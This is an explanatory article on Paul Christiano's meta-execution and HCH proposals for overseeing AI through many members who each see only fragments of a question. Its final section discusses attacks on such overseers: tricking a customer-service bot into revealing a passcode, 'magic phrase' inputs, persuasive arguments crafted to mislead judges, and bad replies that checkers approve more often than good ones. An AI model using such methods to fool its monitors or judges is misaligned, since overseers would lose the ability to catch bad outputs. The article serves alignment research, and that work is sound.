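# Meta-execution: answering a question through many people who each see only a small part of it

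## What is meta-execution, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Meta-execution is a procedure for answering hard questions with a group whose members each see only a small part of the problem. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that try to help the people who operate them), proposed it in 2016. The members may be people or copies of a single AI system. Each member reads a short text, makes one small decision about what should happen next, and passes the result on. Many of these decisions together produce the answer.

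Suppose that engineers submit a thousand-page argument that a new reactor is safe, and someone has to judge whether it holds. An evaluator with one hour has less than four seconds for each page. Under meta-execution, a first member would receive the question and a label standing in for the document, which she would not open. She might ask a second member to find the document's main conclusion and the claims that directly support it, and receive labels for those too. Then she could ask others whether the conclusion follows if all the claims are true, and whether each claim is in fact true. Whoever receives a claim splits it up in the same way, until someone is comparing one figure for the strength of a weld with the figure in a test report. If the two disagree, he says so, and the member above him has to decide whether her claim still holds without the claim about the weld. Each member reports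 an answer to the one above, so the group can answer the original question although nobody has read the whole document. Real arguments may not divide this neatly, and Christiano himself thought the largest uncertainty was whether the procedure could work at all.

### The weak judge

A common way to train an AI system on human judgement is to let it act, have a person rate what it did, and adjust the system towards higher ratings. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a 2018 explainer by the forum user zhukeepa that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the signal as something like a score from 1 to 5 for each action. This works as long as the person can tell good actions from bad ones. A rater can give an attempt to kill the user a low score without a subtle theory of human values. But a rater with an hour for the reactor document can judge only whether the argument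 looks sound, so training on her ratings rewards arguments that look sound even if they aren't.

One could also ask the system to explain itself, as the FAQ recommends. Training would reward the system for answering questions about its reasons in as much detail as the questioner likes, and heavily penalize any answer that turns out to be subversive. Similarly, firms falsify their accounts less when audits are thorough and frequent and getting caught is expensive. The comparison is fair, but an auditor who cannot understand the accounts deters nobody. Christiano has used the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics its overseers cannot understand. They can approve the design and hope for the best, or refuse such proposals and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

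In *Capability amplification*, posted on 2 October 2016, Christiano considers other ways of telling a powerful system what to do and argues that each is inadequate. A system that imitates people will not improve on them. A simple goal, such as minimizing the chance that a bridge collapses, leaves out nearly everything else people care about, and writing down the full list would be a massive project. Training a system on the consequences of its actions would take too long, because many of the important ones take years or decades to appear. The alternative he takes most seriously is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behavior. He thinks it still faces hard philosophical problems and would probably need something like his own proposal in practice anyway.

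That proposal defines a step that turns a policy (a rule for what to do with each possible input) into a better one, and the idea is to repeat the step. This approach avoids having to define good behaviour.

For the judge, this means becoming more capable while continuing to want the same things. The process has to start with a judge people already trust and make that judge more capable, because a stronger AI appointed as judge would itself have needed training by someone able to check its answers. If the judge's aims changed during the process, the result could be worse than the original weak judge, because a capable judge with the wrong aims would pass them on to every system it helped train.

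### Humans Consulting HCH

Meta-execution grew out of an idea called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". The abbreviation contains itself, a joke that Christiano credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher. In the thought experiment, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can use his own machine to consult another copy, and so on without end.

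If one stops after the first round of copies there are two levels, and a small example from *Capability amplification* fits them. Someone asks Hugh which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar, and gives him twenty seconds. He has no idea. He asks one copy how people measure solubility, and the copy replies that they see how much of the substance will dissolve in a fixed quantity of water. A second copy tells him that a litre takes 360 grams of salt. A third puts sugar at 2 kilograms. Hugh divides one by the other and reports that sugar is about six times more soluble. (In the essay the helper is some question-answering system rather than a copy of the person, but the steps are the same.)

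The copies give Hugh more time and attention, because each can spend the full twenty seconds on one small question. They start out knowing only what he knows, so none of them will remember a figure for salt that is not in his memory. But in the full version of HCH, a copy who cannot recall the figure for sugar can ask copies of his own how to work it out.

Nobody can build HCH as defined, because its recursion never ends. Christiano described versions that could be built. In one, a learning algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, an algorithm looks for the answer that a person would rate highest, again after consulting it. Such a system can be no more capable than its underlying algorithm, and he did not know whether it would be as capable. He also thought that making the person at the centre more guarded would make the system more likely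 to reflect that person's interests, but less capable. Despite its problems, HCH was still his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement.

In this basic form, a copy answers one question and Hugh can't ask it another. Meta-execution builds on a stronger form, called strong HCH, in which Hugh can ask the same copy further questions. Messages in strong HCH can also contain pointers, which are labels that let Hugh refer to something and pass it on without reading it.

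### From A to Meta(A)

HCH is the limit of repeating a step that Christiano calls *capability amplification*, which combines many copies of a limited agent into a more capable one with the same values. The amplified policy, A⁺, is an improvement on the starting policy, A, if the people in charge would be happier with it across the situations they expect to meet. A⁺ will certainly need more computation than A. In *Capability amplification*, a run of A takes one second and A⁺ has a day, which is enough time for about 86,000 runs of A one after another.

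The essay also shows how repeating the amplification step leads to HCH. The sequence starts with the empty policy ∅, which does nothing. Then ∅⁺ is what a person can do from scratch within the time limit, and ∅⁺⁺ is what a person can do with ∅⁺ to call on. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, which Christiano calls Ω and describes as very similar to HCH. However many times the step is repeated, the method cannot do a task that Ω cannot do.

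Christiano tests this with an example in which copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short to teach anyone the subject from that starting point, however good the lessons. The copies would then have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understands, with the understanding somehow spread across them all. Christiano concludes that this "sounds like a hard problem".

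Plain questions and answers look hopeless here, because a member has to grasp a concept before she can explain it to someone else. The essay works towards a remedy through a series of schemes. In the first, a leader has one helper, who looks at the problem first and offers a hint. Next, the leader may create any number of helpers and question them. Then the helpers may create helpers too, and their messages may contain pointers to one another, so that a member can pass on something much larger than she could read. The most general scheme adds a shared memory on which members can run programs. Christiano later added a note calling meta-execution his best current proposal and essentially a formalisation of this last scheme.

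Meta-execution starts with an efficient agent A that competently pursues some values, and aims to use many copies of A to build another agent, Meta(A), that has the same values but is more powerful and more robust. "More robust" means harder to attack, where an attack is an input that makes an agent stop cooperating or judge badly. *Universality and security amplification* expresses the hope that the copies will break a complicated input into pieces simple enough to be safe for whichever copy handles them.

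The method is called meta-execution because A executes the procedure for making a decision, rather than being asked to make the decision. A does this by repeatedly answering the question "what should happen next?"

Christiano summarized meta-execution more briefly as "HCH + annotated functional programming + a level of indirection". Donovan, in *What does meta execution without indirection look like*, says that he cannot tell what the indirection is for. His best guess is that without it, the group would start from the particular question somebody wants answered, whereas meta-execution starts from the generic question of what the agent should do next. He also wonders whether HCH and the programming style supply the capability and the indirection supplies the security. That division is probably too clean. Pointers seem to provide both capability and security, since they let a member work with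 something she could not read and also keep her from reading it.

Christiano wanted A to have "the same values" only in the modest sense of being *corrigible*, which doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for people. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* roughly defines this as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control". A corrigible agent is also honest and lets the user correct its mistakes. Good intentions would not be enough, because instructions become garbled as they pass between well-meaning assistants, and the hundredth may be working towards a badly distorted version of the original request. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* explains that a corrigible agent is also extremely cautious about whether it really is helping, so it asks when it is unsure what the user would approve of.

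Meta-execution can require a very large group. If every member consults ten others, and the consulting goes five levels down from the top, one answer takes more than 111,000 members. To address this, Christiano relies on *distillation*, which means training a fast model to reproduce what the slow group would answer. Copies of the fast model can then be the members of the next group. The training method that alternates these two steps is called iterated amplification.

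### History of the term

Christiano developed these ideas on his blog in 2016. He posted the definition of HCH on 29 January and a post on capability amplification on 2 October. He had earlier called capability amplification "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", but dropped both names as too broad. His essay on security amplification, posted on 26 October, already proposed meta-execution as the way to make an agent harder to attack.

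Two years later, Christiano (2018) collected the posts in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence on the Alignment Forum, which is a discussion site for researchers in the field. The sequence is dated 29 October 2018 and also includes some newer pieces by Christiano and others. *Capability amplification* appeared there on 20 January 2019, and "Meta-execution", the last post, was announced for 8 February.

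Meta-execution did not catch on. A forum user later asked why people so rarely discussed it or security amplification any more, after searching the neighbouring site LessWrong and finding only one passing reference to either phrase in three years. Part of the reason may be that Christiano had moved on. He added a note to his work saying that meta-execution could not provide security by itself. In 2021 or after, a reader asked him whether iterated amplification was still being pursued as an alignment paradigm. He replied that he still thought it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though nobody had worked it out in full, but that he now saw limits to how capable the resulting models could become. Those limits had led him to a related method, imitative generalisation.

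The wider idea became more widely used than the term "meta-execution", under the name *factored cognition*. Ought, a research organisation, gave that name to its project of solving hard problems through small contributions from workers who lack the wider context. A post with that title by Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought is in the same Alignment Forum sequence. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* defines H as a human worker who has 15 minutes for a short task, and looks for a procedure f(x, n) that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. The sample tasks include explaining why somebody in a book acted as they did, deciding how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good, and writing a paper that substantially advances research on natural language processing. If n is 4,000, the workers can put in up to 1,000 hours between them, but each call lasts at most 15 minutes,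 including the time the worker needs to learn what the task is about.

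## How does the group answer a question that none of its members sees whole?

The members of a meta-execution group work on messages, which are short texts with pointers to other messages or to members. Christiano writes the pointers as colours in square brackets, as in "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]". Here [green] points to the first element, and [purple] points to another message that describes the rest of the list in the same form. The last message in the chain describes an empty list. A list of a million names becomes a long chain of messages, each of which takes a few seconds to read. A book can be a tree of messages, with a top message that points to the chapters and a message for each chapter that points to its paragraphs.

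A pointer can also refer to a member of the group. In Christiano's example, someone is asked for the smallest element of a list "according to [blue]", where [blue] is a member who can say which of two things is larger. The person asked needn't know what the list contains or in what sense one item is smaller than another. She can send [blue] the pointers to two items at a time and keep whichever one [blue] says is smaller.

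### What a member can do

A run starts with a tree of messages that stands for the question "what should be done?" The top message asks what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. The agent here is the whole group acting as one. Everything it remembers from earlier is behind [red], and whatever the user has just sent is behind [blue]. The first member sees only the top message, and she has four operations to choose from:

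1. She can look at a pointer. The message behind it becomes visible to her, along with any pointers it contains.
2. She can create a new member, and she gets a pointer to that member.
3. She can send a message to a member and read the reply. Her message may include any pointer she can see, and she can put a new message inside a longer one by writing it in parentheses.
4. She can reply, which ends her part in the work. The reply goes to her parent, the member who sent her the question.

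Each member sees the result of one operation before choosing the next. The first member has no parent, so her reply determines what the whole system does. Every other member's reply goes to her parent, who uses it to work out a reply of her own.

The members have to use their own judgement to decide how to split a question, which pointers are worth opening, and when an answer is good enough to send, because these rules don't determine those things.

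### Messages and members stay as they are

Once a message exists, nobody can alter it. A member who sends the request "sort the list [purple]" might get back "the sorted version is [black]", and [purple] still points to the unsorted list. A new tree can share parts with an old one, which reduces copying. To add a name to the front of a million-name list, a member writes one message containing the new name and a pointer to the old list.

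Members don't change when they answer questions, either. Christiano assumes that A, the agent whose copies make up the group, is a digital system that the operators can save and copy freely. Someone who asks A a question receives an answer and a pointer to a new agent, A′, which remembers the exchange. The original A is still available, with no memory of it. The person asking can put a follow-up to A′, or go back to A and rephrase the question without the first answer influencing the second.

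Human members cannot be rewound like this. Ought, whose taxonomy covers groups of human workers, proposes replacing a worker's memory with her workspace, the written record of what she has seen and done. When a follow-up arrives, a different worker reads the record and continues the work. Anything the earlier worker understood but did not write down is lost.

Waiting for replies is also a problem, because a worker with 15 minutes may need a reply that takes hundreds of other people a week to produce. If her clock stops while she waits, she gains extra time to think, which breaks the time limit the method depends on. If it keeps running, nobody can ask a question that takes longer than 15 minutes to answer. Ought also considers having her write a simple program in advance to combine the replies, but this restricts what she can do with them. It prefers to stop the clock and, when the reply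 arrives, give the workspace to a new worker with the previous worker's notes.

### Turning a reply into an output

The first member's reply is a message that may contain many pointers, but the user needs a string of characters. Christiano therefore splits the starting question in two. The group first answers what string the agent should output, and then what state the agent should end up in. The state is just a message, so it needs no further processing, and [red] can point to it the next time.

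To extract the string, the program around the group asks for its first character, then for the rest of the string. For each character, it asks for the ASCII code, the number computers use to represent that character. It can determine the number by asking whether it is zero and, if not, whether it is even or odd.

Suppose the string is "Yes". The code for Y is 89, which is not zero and is odd. The natural next step is to halve the number, drop any remainder, and ask again about 44, then 22, 11, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The odd-or-even answers give the binary digits of 89 from right to left. The letter Y takes eight questions about zero and seven about odd or even, 15 in all. The whole word takes 45, plus the questions that find out where it ends. If a reply is anything but a plain "yes" or "no", the program repeats the question.

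This is a laborious way to print three letters, but it lets the members do all the interpreting of language, and the program only has to recognise two words.

### Budgets

A group that can always create another member needs some reason to stop. Christiano gives the first member a budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Looking at a pointer and sending a message each use one operation. Anyone who sends a question must include part of her budget. The recipient uses what she needs and can return the rest with her reply. A member with nothing left must reply at once, though her reply may be an error message that explains what went wrong and requests more.

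For example, someone might want to know the length of a three-item list and give the first member 10 operations.

| Member | Budget on arrival | What she reads | What she does next | Budget returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | "How long is the list [purple]?" Behind [purple]: a first element [green] and remaining elements [white] | Asks member 2 how long [white] is, and hands over 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | "How long is the list [white]?" Behind [white]: a first element [blue] and remaining elements [gold] | Asks member 3 how long [gold] is, and hands over 6 | 3 |
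| 3 | 6 | "How long is the list [gold]?" Behind [gold]: a first element [grey] and remaining elements [black] | Asks member 4 how long [black] is, and hands over 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | "How long is the list [black]?" Behind [black]: "the empty list" | Replies "0" | 3 |

Member 3 adds one for the element she knows about and replies "1". Member 2 replies "2", and member 1 replies "3". Members 1 to 3 use two operations each, one to look and one to send, and member 4 uses one. Together they use seven of the original ten operations, leaving three.

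With a budget of six operations, member 4 would receive none. She could not look behind [black] and would have to reply that she needed one more operation. Member 1 could still report that the list has at least three items, and whoever asked could decide whether the exact number is worth another attempt.

Budgets also fix a defect in HCH. If every copy of Hugh passes his question unchanged to another copy, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. Whenever the questions go on forever, the definition of HCH does not determine a single answer. Under a budget, passing on the question uses up an operation, so some copy eventually has to reply, even if only to report that the budget has run out.

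The members still have to divide the budget sensibly. Unused operations come back, so giving a colleague too many does no harm unless she wastes them. In Ought's slightly different description of the same arrangement, a worker sets a maximum for each question she sends, and the system later deducts what the recipient used.

### Annotated functional programming

The list example already uses the "annotated functional programming" in Christiano's formula. Functional programming is a style in which a program computes new values from old ones without overwriting any. Christiano compares his scheme to Lisp, an old programming language well suited to this style. The four members followed the same definition of a list's length that a Lisp programmer would write in two lines: an empty list has length zero, and any other list is one longer than its remainder.

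The annotation is the ordinary language in the messages. In a normal program, someone has to define length before the computer can compute it. Member 1 had no such definition, but she read a sentence describing a list and thought of asking about the remainder. A group like this can also be asked how many of the letters in a list sound angry, and it would be hard to write a two-line Lisp program to answer that.

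Pointers allow the list to be long. Ought explains that a group whose members have to write everything out in full cannot sort a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first worker. Its example is multiplying 351 by 5019. A worker might ask separately for 300, 50 and 1 times 5019, get 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and add them up to 1,761,669. She could also replace the numbers with pointers, so that the next worker reads only "What is #1 * #2?" and can either open the pointers or pass them on unopened. There is little reason to do this with numbers this small, but if each had ten thousand digits, pointers would let a worker plan the multiplication and leave the digits to others.

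A decision that someone makes without opening a pointer is equally good for anything that might be behind it. In the list example nobody looked at [green], [blue] or [grey], so the work would have been the same for a list of names, invoices or novels. The members made only four kinds of decision:

- On reading a question about a list's length, look at the list.
- If it has a first element, ask about the remainder.
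- If it is empty, reply "0".
- When a reply comes back, reply with one more.

If the replies also use pointers, as in "one more than [red]", these four decisions are enough for a list of any length. Ought suggests saving each decision and reusing it when the same visible text appears again. A list of a million items would then take about two million operations, nearly all of which would reuse saved decisions.

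### Weak and strong HCH

The basic form of HCH, without follow-up questions or pointers, is now called weak HCH. In both weak and strong HCH, a copy may consult several others, so both form trees. Some readers have mistaken weak HCH for a single chain of copies.

Follow-up questions save work and clear up misunderstandings. Suppose Hugh asks a copy for the total of a long invoice, hears "4,300", and wants to know whether that includes tax. Under weak HCH he must ask a new copy, who has to read the invoice again, while under strong HCH he can ask the copy who has just read it. Ought labels an agent @1 before it has seen anything, @2 after one exchange and @3 after two. The person asking can return to any of these versions as often as she likes.

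Pointers make a larger theoretical difference, which can be measured using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* replaces the person with an idealised computer that can solve any problem whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It also assumes the machine this person consults has learned to give exactly the answers the person would give. Under these assumptions, weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question.

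The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The question is whether the machine accepts its input. A copy of the person receives the question "What state is the machine in after step i, and what symbol is under the head?" He asks one other copy for the state and the symbol under the head at step i − 1, a second for the symbol to the left of the head, and a third for the symbol to the right. From their replies he works out step i. Copies answer questions about symbols further along the tape in the same way, by asking about the step before, until they reach step 0, where everyone knows what is on the tape.

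An earlier proof by the same author had each copy write out the whole tape for the next one. This worked only while the tape stayed reasonably short, so the proof covered a smaller class of problems. The newer proof needs only the step number. Even if the machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, that number has at most 31 digits and fits easily into a message.

Strong HCH can solve more problems, because the tape itself can be behind pointers. The copies store it as a chain of cells, each linked to its neighbours on both sides. A copy reads the cell under the head, carries out one step and passes the pointers to the next copy. The tape can be any length, since nobody ever writes it out in full. Strong HCH can therefore solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer could settle with unlimited time and memory.

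These results set no limit on the number of copies, so we can learn little from them about a group with a fixed budget. Pointers don't let a group with a budget of 10⁹ operations perform any more than that. People also can't do everything the idealised computer can. Complexity theory counts multiplying a trillion numbers together as an easy problem, but no person could do it. Most importantly, the copies in the proof have a program to follow, whereas someone judging the safety of a reactor has to work out what to ask. The proofs do show that the message format itself is not an obstacle. If a group with pointers and enough members fails at a task that some computer program could do, its members must have failed to find the steps or to carry them out properly.

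One reader of Christiano's sequence saw a danger in allowing follow-up questions. During iterated amplification, the helper soon becomes more capable than the person consulting it. She could then keep questioning the same helper and leave the thinking to it, so nobody would be splitting the problem into small parts any more. The reader suggested that she could be told not to do this, but that follow-up questions would then increase capability and somewhat reduce security. The worry is fair, because a copy that has answered fifty questions remembers fifty exchanges, which is much more than a few short messages. The budget limits the group's total work but doesn't limit how much of it one copy takes in.

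### The level of indirection

Everything so far would work if the first member read the user's question directly. In meta-execution she starts from the generic question instead, and [blue] stands in for the user's question.

Christiano's program expresses this as Meta(HCH(A, n)). HCH(A, n) is a group of copies of A that answers questions using at most n operations. Meta turns the group into an agent by giving it the generic question each time an input arrives, then extracting the output and the new state from its reply. Like A, the resulting agent takes an input, produces an output and remembers something for the next time, so it can replace A anywhere, including as a member of another group.

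Ought describes that last possibility. It starts with any scheme in which a group calls on a human worker, H, to choose the next step, and replaces H with a second group. Whenever the first group needs a step, the second group works out what it should be through a tree of decisions. The second group still consists of human workers, but they see the first group's situation only through pointers.

The pointers can go down to single letters. In Ought's example, #1 is a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. Word #2 starts with letter #4, which is "R", and continues with letters #5, which start with "e". A worker reading the question this way needs about two looks for every letter.

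The indirection, whose purpose puzzled Donovan, lets the person at the top of the group have others examine the original question piece by piece instead of reading it herself. This may protect her if the question is an attack. Without the indirection, she would read the question as plain text, even in a group that splits everything into tiny parts.

Indirection also helps when the world changes during the work, as it does in any conversation. Reading a reply changes the user's situation, and nobody can undo that change. Ought suggests putting everything observed so far behind one pointer, asking the group what to do next, and starting again with a longer record after the user responds. It also suggests an alternative, a special pointer to the user that nobody can copy. Sending a message uses up this pointer, and a new one comes back with the user's reply, so two members can't talk to the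 same user at once.

Having a second group choose each step greatly increases the work. In a hypothetical example, if answering a question takes 100 steps and the second group uses 1,000 operations to choose each one, the answer takes 100,000 operations. Reusing saved decisions would reduce this number, because a step chosen without opening the pointers can be used for many different questions.

### Why nobody may overwrite anything

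Christiano thinks the group has little room to depart from the functional design if it is to keep its members' values, even though many kinds of computation can carry out any program and most everyday programs change what is in memory as they run. His argument is about what a member has to know to act well.

Suppose a group is planning a wedding using a shared whiteboard. One member works out that the food will cost 8,000 and writes "total: 8,000". Another adds 3,000 for the hall and changes the figure to 11,000. A third, who was told that the total on the board was for food, divides it by the number of guests and reports that the menu is too expensive. Each of them acted sensibly given what they could see. To judge whether the second member was right to change the figure, we would need to know who else was going to use it and what they thought it meant.

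Programmers handle this with conventions about who may change which parts of memory and when, and these differ from program to program. Christiano points out that in meta-execution the members would have to start with a set of conventions and the group could not change them later, so the conventions would have to suit every task the group might face.

Without overwriting, a member affects the rest of the group only through her messages and her reply. She doesn't need to know what the others are doing. She has to answer the question in front of her accurately and helpfully, and people already have a reasonable idea of what that means. Ought's rule is to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that created you. Someone checking her work could judge the reply against the question and the messages behind its pointers, without looking at the rest of the tree.

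This is a good reason to keep members away from a shared memory, though some accounts of strong HCH include one. It is a weaker reason to avoid changes that stay within one member's own view. Ought considers giving each workspace a few labelled slots, called registers, where a new result can replace an old one. The workspace then stays small however long the task goes on, and nobody else's data changes. But if workers take turns at the same workspace, the later ones can't see what the earlier ones erased.

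Another difficulty is that replies are final. If a member notices her mistake a day later, her parent has already used the answer. Ought sketches a version in which every workspace stays open for improvement. When someone corrects an answer, the system marks the work that relied on it as stale, for another worker to revise. The system would have to choose which workspace needs attention next, since no worker sees more than one, and Ought is unsure how budgets should work in it. Christiano asked readers to tell him of any comparably natural alternative.

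### One question through two levels

In an invented example, a tenant asks whether she may keep her dog, and attaches her lease and some papers about the dog. The group has a budget of 40 operations. To keep the example short, the documents are already trees of messages with sensible headings. A real lease would probably arrive as one long string of characters, and the members would have to find the headings themselves.

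Ruth, the first member, reads, "What string should an agent in state [red] output after receiving input [blue]?" She looks at [blue] and reads, "A tenant asks whether she may keep (her dog [grey]) under (her lease [green])." She creates three members, Sam, Tara and Umar, without opening either document, and gives each a question and 8 operations.

| Member | Question received | Messages opened | Reply |
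|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | "Which rule in (the lease [green]) covers dogs?" | [green]: "A lease with (definitions [white]), (rules for tenants [gold]) and (letters added later [pink])." [gold]: "Rules on (noise [brown]), (animals [orange]) and (repairs [black])." | "Probably (the rule on animals [orange])." |
| Tara | "Which dogs does (the rule [orange]) allow?" | [orange]: "No animals except small pets, as defined in [violet]." [violet]: "Small pets are caged animals and dogs under ten kilograms." | "Only dogs under ten kilograms." |
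| Umar | "What breed is (the dog [grey]), and is it under ten kilograms?" | [grey]: "A beagle, with (a vet's record [silver])." [silver]: "Weight in March: 11.2 kilograms." | "It is a beagle. At 11.2 kilograms it is too heavy." |

Ruth has seen only one rule, which would mean the dog has to go, but leases often contain exceptions. She goes back to the version of Sam who has already looked at the lease, gives him another 8 operations, and asks whether anything else in the lease might override the rule on animals. He remembers the letters and opens [pink], which reads, "One letter, in which the landlord agrees to the tenant's beagle." He reports this to Ruth, who replies that the tenant may keep the dog.

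The group has used 12 of its 40 operations. Ruth used one to look at the input and four to send messages, and the others used seven to open messages. Ruth never read the lease, Tara knew nothing about the beagle, and nobody opened the rules on noise and repairs. If Ruth had not thought of the last question, she would have given the tenant the wrong answer, even though everything Sam, Tara and Umar had told her was true.

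## Why might showing each person less make the group harder to corrupt?

A group can give a bad answer because some of its members made chance mistakes, or because someone found an input that makes every copy of a member go wrong. Adding more copies helps only with chance mistakes. Christiano hoped that small messages would reduce the danger from such inputs.

### Random failures and attacks

Suppose three copies of a clerk check the same invoice and the majority decides. If each copy errs independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong on about one invoice in 3,400 instead of one in 100, because at least two copies have to err. But if the invoice comes with a forged note from the head of accounts, and this clerk always believes such notes, every copy will approve it, even if there are a hundred of them.

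Christiano calls the defence against slips *reliability amplification* and the defence against forged notes *security amplification*. Dividing the work makes slips matter more. If ten members contribute to an answer and any one can spoil it, a 1% failure rate for each member gives the group a failure rate of almost 10%.

In Christiano's scheme for reliability, three agents talk and each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and a program picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Computer engineers use simple majority votes for the same purpose, which suits calculations with one right answer, but a question about what to do may have many. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below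 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a malicious superintelligence would probably dominate a discussion with two people. Their errors have to be independent too, and three copies of a digital system that start in the same state and read the same message will make the same mistake unless their work includes some randomness.

In August 2026, Watts and Sokol measured how much voting helps language models in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model wrote a reply, six checkers judged it separately, and the model had to try again if fewer than four approved. In one task, a user insisted on a plausible wrong answer to a maths problem. The model gave a wrong answer 62% of the time without checkers, while 15.6% of the accepted replies were wrong with them. In the other task, a user tried to trick a customer-service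 bot into revealing a passcode, and voting cut the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. The models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were old and each task used a single trick, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

They prove that adding checkers can make failures as rare as one likes, provided that some safe reply wins approval more often than any unsafe reply does. That condition matters more here. Suppose a model writes a good reply and a bad one equally often, and a checker approves the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 90% of the time. With one checker, 53% of the accepted replies are bad. If twenty checkers must all approve, 91% are bad. Adding checkers therefore helps anyone who can write a bad reply that checkers approve more often than good ones.

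Neither trick was aimed at the checkers. In the maths task, they saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's insistence. This is a simple case of protecting a judge by showing it less.

### What security amplification has to achieve

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly. Such inputs don't matter if nobody could find one in a lifetime. But training on a judge's approval is itself a search, and it may find inputs on which her judgement fails even if nobody planned an attack. A model that learns to imitate her will have the same weaknesses.

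Christiano wants each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If an attack takes one day to find at first and each round doubles the time, it takes 1,024 days after ten rounds, compared with eleven if each round only adds a day. The starting agent must already be fairly secure, since little can be done for someone who breaks down at random questions. Even complete success would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human judge, and the learning algorithm may add its own. He also did not offer the method as a way to protect a judge from the system she is training. Distillation already requires her to supervise that system well.

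In Christiano's case for meta-execution, an attacker controls the input to the whole group, but only the members who open small pieces of that input read the attacker's words. The others read messages from colleagues who are trying to write things that everyone can handle safely. An attack has to survive this rewriting to reach them. Christiano considers three invented weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, but he doesn't claim to prove that meta-execution would fix any of them.

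### The magic phrase

Suppose a member fails badly whenever she sees the words "not playing solitaire", and doesn't know this about herself. Christiano makes the problem harder by supposing that she fails even if she only thinks of the phrase. If she reads a text one letter at a time and gets as far as "not playing so", she may guess the ending, which would make her fail.

A capable group with plenty of time might find the weakness and work around it. Christiano rules out relying on this because attackers may be cleverer than the group and find the phrase first, so the defence has to work even when nobody in the group knows the phrase.

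Under meta-execution, the first member receives only "the string with list of characters [x]". Other members sort the characters into words, and each word is read by a member who can answer questions about it. The sentence might become "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". Here [y] stands for a message that something does not satisfy the property [z], and [z] stands for a message about currently performing the action [w]. A member who has opened [w] knows that it is a card game. The group could then work out whether the man in the sentence is free to answer the telephone, without anyone having seen the three words together.

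Pointers limit what each member sees, but members also write messages, and one of them could innocently produce the phrase while explaining to her parent why the man is free. An attacker who knew the phrase could write a story whose most natural summary contains it. Christiano proposes that members distrust the input and vary their wording at random, so that no input can make them likely to use any particular unusual phrase. The attacker then has to set up a situation in which people who are trying to be unpredictable will probably say the phrase anyway. That sounds harder, but how much harder is a guess. Christiano does not try to protect a member who can be corrupted by an ordinary phrase, such as "one more", because he thinks that member was not secure enough to begin with.

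A group that sends enough messages will also produce the phrase by accident. If it appears once in a million messages, it will appear about ten times in ten million. Voting can correct these accidents, since copies that choose their words independently will rarely produce the phrase together.

Reading every text word by word would be extremely slow, and Christiano doesn't expect the group to do it all at once. In one round, members might cut a thousand-word message into sentences and read each sentence whole. In another round, they would cut the sentences into words.

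He also proposed a test that needs no AI. Experimenters pick a simple idea and see whether a group of people can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when the inputs are designed to make someone in the group encounter it.

### The argument that convinces when it shouldn't

Hiding words doesn't help if the group's task is to judge an argument. In Christiano's second case, a member's beliefs usually become more accurate when she hears other people's arguments. A much stronger intelligence might write arguments that persuade her without giving her any good reason to change her mind. In the extreme case, it could persuade her of almost anything.

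At some point a member has to decide whether the conclusion follows, and to make this safer, the group would have to split up the deciding as well as the reading. A member might receive "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and leave all three pointers closed, so that the argument's wording could not sway her. She could ask one colleague whether [x] mentions anything that neither premise mentions, and another to look for a case in which both premises hold and [x] is false.

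Christiano believes that people can find procedures for judging an argument that are at least slightly more abstract than reading it and seeing how it strikes them, and that they would trust these procedures more. He regards this as an experimental question. Researchers could have people judge the same arguments both ways and compare the results long before powerful AI exists.

Whether the abstract procedure is also more secure depends on what it means to be convinced wrongly. Suppose someone you trust completely tells you that you will soon hear an argument, evaluate it correctly, and end up believing X. You might as well believe X now. Christiano suggests that, on this view, you evaluated an argument wrongly if fully understanding how it persuaded you would make you think it should not have.

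This lets the group check itself. A member can read a record of the evaluation, with lines such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]", and ask whether those steps should have convinced anybody. If a wrong conclusion still passes, one of the steps may contain a bad inference, and the group can split that step further. Or the member may have misjudged the record, in which case she can examine a record of how she judged it, and so on.

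An attacker might find an argument that convinces a person, where the account of how it convinced her also convinces her, and so on at every level. Christiano calls this a kind of *fixed point*. If one exists, further rounds of amplification cannot make an attack any harder than finding that argument.

Christiano had great difficulty constructing a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument which survives so much scrutiny deserves to be called unreasonable. But his failure to think of one is weak evidence, because the worry is about arguers far cleverer than he is. Some everyday errors are close to being examples. A man who has seen a coin land heads five times concludes that tails is now more likely. Asked to review that step, he approves it because he still holds the belief that led him to take it, and copies of him approve it for the same reason. A smaller question, such as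 whether a coin can be affected by its earlier tosses, might expose the mistake. But if his idea of what counts as a good reason is itself wrong, there may be no question small enough to expose it.

Christiano thought it much more likely that the group could not evaluate arguments this way at all, and that someone would have to read each argument in full.

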